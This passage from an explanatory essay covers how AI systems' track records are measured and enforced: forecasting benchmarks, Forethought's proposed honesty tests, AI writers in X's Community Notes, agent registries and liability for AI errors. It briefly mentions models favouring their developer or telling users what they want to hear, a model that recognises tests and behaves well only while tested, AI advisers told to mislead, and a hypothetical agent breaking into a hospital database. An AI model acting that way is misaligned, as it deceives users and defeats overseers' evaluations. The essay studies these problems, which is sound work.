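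Metaculus also compares a team of its ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores so far, where a score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
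| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck, though four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten bots, so choosing bots by their records is a better way to get a good forecast than counting how many agree.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs another test, ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, disagreed. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024, when the forecasters worked largely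 alone and rarely updated their predictions. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as those forecasts age.

Good Judgment also notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices that the testers had shown it. A system that copies market prices will match the market's record without adding any information. The current leaders may not be doing this, but nobody has ruled it out. The Metaculus results don't depend on old human forecasts, because the professionals answer new questions every season, and these results also show near-parity.

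AI systems may be weaker on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else happened first. Alexander reports that the institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on these. Experts he spoke to think the systems have improved but still trail superforecasters. Claims about causes, such as Lind's claim about immigration and support for welfare, are even harder to score. The institute is trying this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

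### Tests of honesty

A good forecasting record may not predict how a system does on other work, as the conditional questions show, so readers need separate records for separate kinds of task. A model could also get its facts right and still favour its developer or tell users what they want to hear. Forethought proposes measuring these habits with what it calls epistemic virtue tests and publishing the results as a league table. In the flip test, for example, a tester gives the model the same scenario twice and changes only the name of the company. If the model rates a safety lapse as serious at a rival but minor at its own developer, it is biased. A similar test swaps the opinions that the user seems to hold.

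Other tests would score stated probabilities with a proper scoring rule and penalise hedging that obscures the model's position. Forethought would also change the tests periodically so that developers can't train models to pass them. That would not fully solve the problem Jia Tan posed for XZ Utils, because a model that can recognise a test may behave well only while being tested.

### Community Notes

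The social network X already gives AI systems a standing they can gain or lose. In its Community Notes programme, users write short corrections to posts and rate each other's corrections. DiResta (2026) explains in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that a note appears on a post only if enough raters with different perspectives find it fair and accurate.

X estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings. It then separates the part of a note's ratings that depends on viewpoint from the part that doesn't, and normally shows the note if the second part reaches 0.40. In a simplified version,

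rating = baseline + helpfulness + slant × viewpoint,

where a rater's viewpoint is +1 or −1. Suppose the baseline is 0.3, and 90 raters are on one side and ten on the other. A partisan note that pleases 90% of the larger side and nobody on the smaller side has an average rating of 0.81, but its helpfulness is only 0.15. A note that pleases 70% of each side has a lower average, 0.70, but its helpfulness is 0.40, so X would show it.

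AI systems can write notes under the same rule, but people do the rating. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* that an AI writer must first pass automatic checks, for example that its links work and its notes are not abusive. After that, the lower its hit rate, the share of its notes that raters approve, the fewer notes it may submit. Miller and colleagues, who include people who built Community Notes, found in June 2026 that AI notes added to people's contributions instead of replacing them.

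The system limits the supply of notes because raters' time is scarce, and ratings don't depend on whether a note's author has a mind. However, an AI writer's record measures agreement between people who usually disagree, not truth. X won't show an accurate correction about an election if one side rejects it. The hit rate also gives operators a reason to avoid such topics and write about scams and mislabelled photographs instead.

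Another concern is who controls the AI writers. An article listed with Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* reports that eight bots write half of all Community Notes, and DiResta found that X itself runs the six dominant AI writers. X both sets the rules for admitting AI writers and runs the most successful ones, and human raters are the main check on the company.

### Registries and lists of incidents

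If an agent works on more than one platform, its record has to be available on all of them. In August 2025, developers who use Ethereum, a public ledger maintained by thousands of computers, proposed a standard for this called ERC-8004. It describes three registries, which hold agents' identities, feedback from their clients, and the results of independent checks on their work.

The standard bars an agent's owner from leaving feedback on it, but the owner can open other accounts to do so. The standard warns of such Sybil attacks and leaves readers to choose which clients' feedback to count. The agent's identity is a token that the owner can sell or give away, and the owner can also change the file that describes the agent. A buyer could therefore acquire a good record and run a different model under it, and a registry like this would show only that the ledger entry was the same one as before.

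A developer can also publish a list of cases in which its agents misbehaved. Readers can't calculate a failure rate from such a list unless they know how many tasks the agents performed, since 20 failures in 1,000 tasks is far worse than 20 in a billion. The list also includes only what the developer noticed and chose to publish, so a company that looks harder for failures will seem to have worse agents. Readers can learn more from such a list about how agents fail than about how often they do.

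### Whether users notice a bad record

If users could tell good assistants from bad ones through experience, published records would matter less. Jones and colleagues tested whether they can in four experiments. People answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them, one at a time, with an adviser. The table covers two experiments in which the AI adviser was right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all four. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the participant, and the table shows how often it persuaded them.

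| Fifth question | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure, had seen the correct answers | 95% | 61% |
| Participant sure and right, had seen the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participant sure and right, had not seen them | 38% | 48% |

An adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row still persuaded most participants who were unsure, even when they had seen the correct answers. The 10-point difference in the last row could easily be due to chance.

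In an experiment that compared AI with human advisers, trust in the AI started high and fell only when participants saw errors. The AI persuaded 83% of participants in the first conversation, while human advisers persuaded 50%. A good record also helped the AI more. An AI adviser that had given four right answers persuaded participants 90% of the time, against 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

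Participants could say roughly how often a bad adviser had been wrong if they had seen the correct answers, but could not tell whether it was mistaken or had been told to mislead them. The difference matters because they might correct a mistaken adviser but should stop using a deceptive one.

Most of the participants were psychology students, they had only five short conversations, and the researchers had told the AI to be as persuasive as possible. Ordinary assistants are right much more often, so each error is harder to notice. Outside a laboratory, users may also learn the correct answer months later or never. A published record could give them the feedback they lack, provided someone other than the assistant shows it to them.

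### Who pays when the record is bad

A model loses nothing when its track record is bad. The operator can delete the agent, and the developer can retire the version. Reputation keeps an author honest because she would lose it if checkers caught her lying, so for AI output a person or a company has to bear the loss.

LessWrong and arXiv hold the person who publishes AI-generated text responsible for its errors. This is fair when she could have found the error with reasonable effort, as with an invented reference. This rule doesn't help someone who acts on a chatbot's advice, because nobody publishes that advice.

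Freiman would look to the people and institutions behind the system, but sharing the blame weakens the deterrent. Suppose a party saves 1 by skipping precautions but, if caught, loses that saving and a further 19 in standing. If one party bears the whole loss, the community has to check just over 1 claim in 20, or 5%, to deter it. If four parties share the loss equally and each saves 1 by skipping its own precautions, each risks only 4.75 in standing, and the community has to check just over 1 ÷ (1 + 4.75), or about 17%, of claims.

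Putting the whole loss on the party that could most easily have prevented the error works better. An operator who instructs a model to mislead customers should pay for that, however good the model's general record is. A developer should pay when its agent does damage after a routine instruction, because the user had no way to foresee it.

Penalties should also be lower for companies that report their own failures, or companies will report fewer of them. If an agent breaks into a hospital's database, a company that stays silent for three months should face a larger penalty than one that reports the break-in the same day.

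If no rule determines who bears the loss from an error, it stays with whoever relied on the output. The councillor who votes to cut a programme because of Lind's report will have to explain herself to the families who lose it, even if the error came from an agent none of them knew about.
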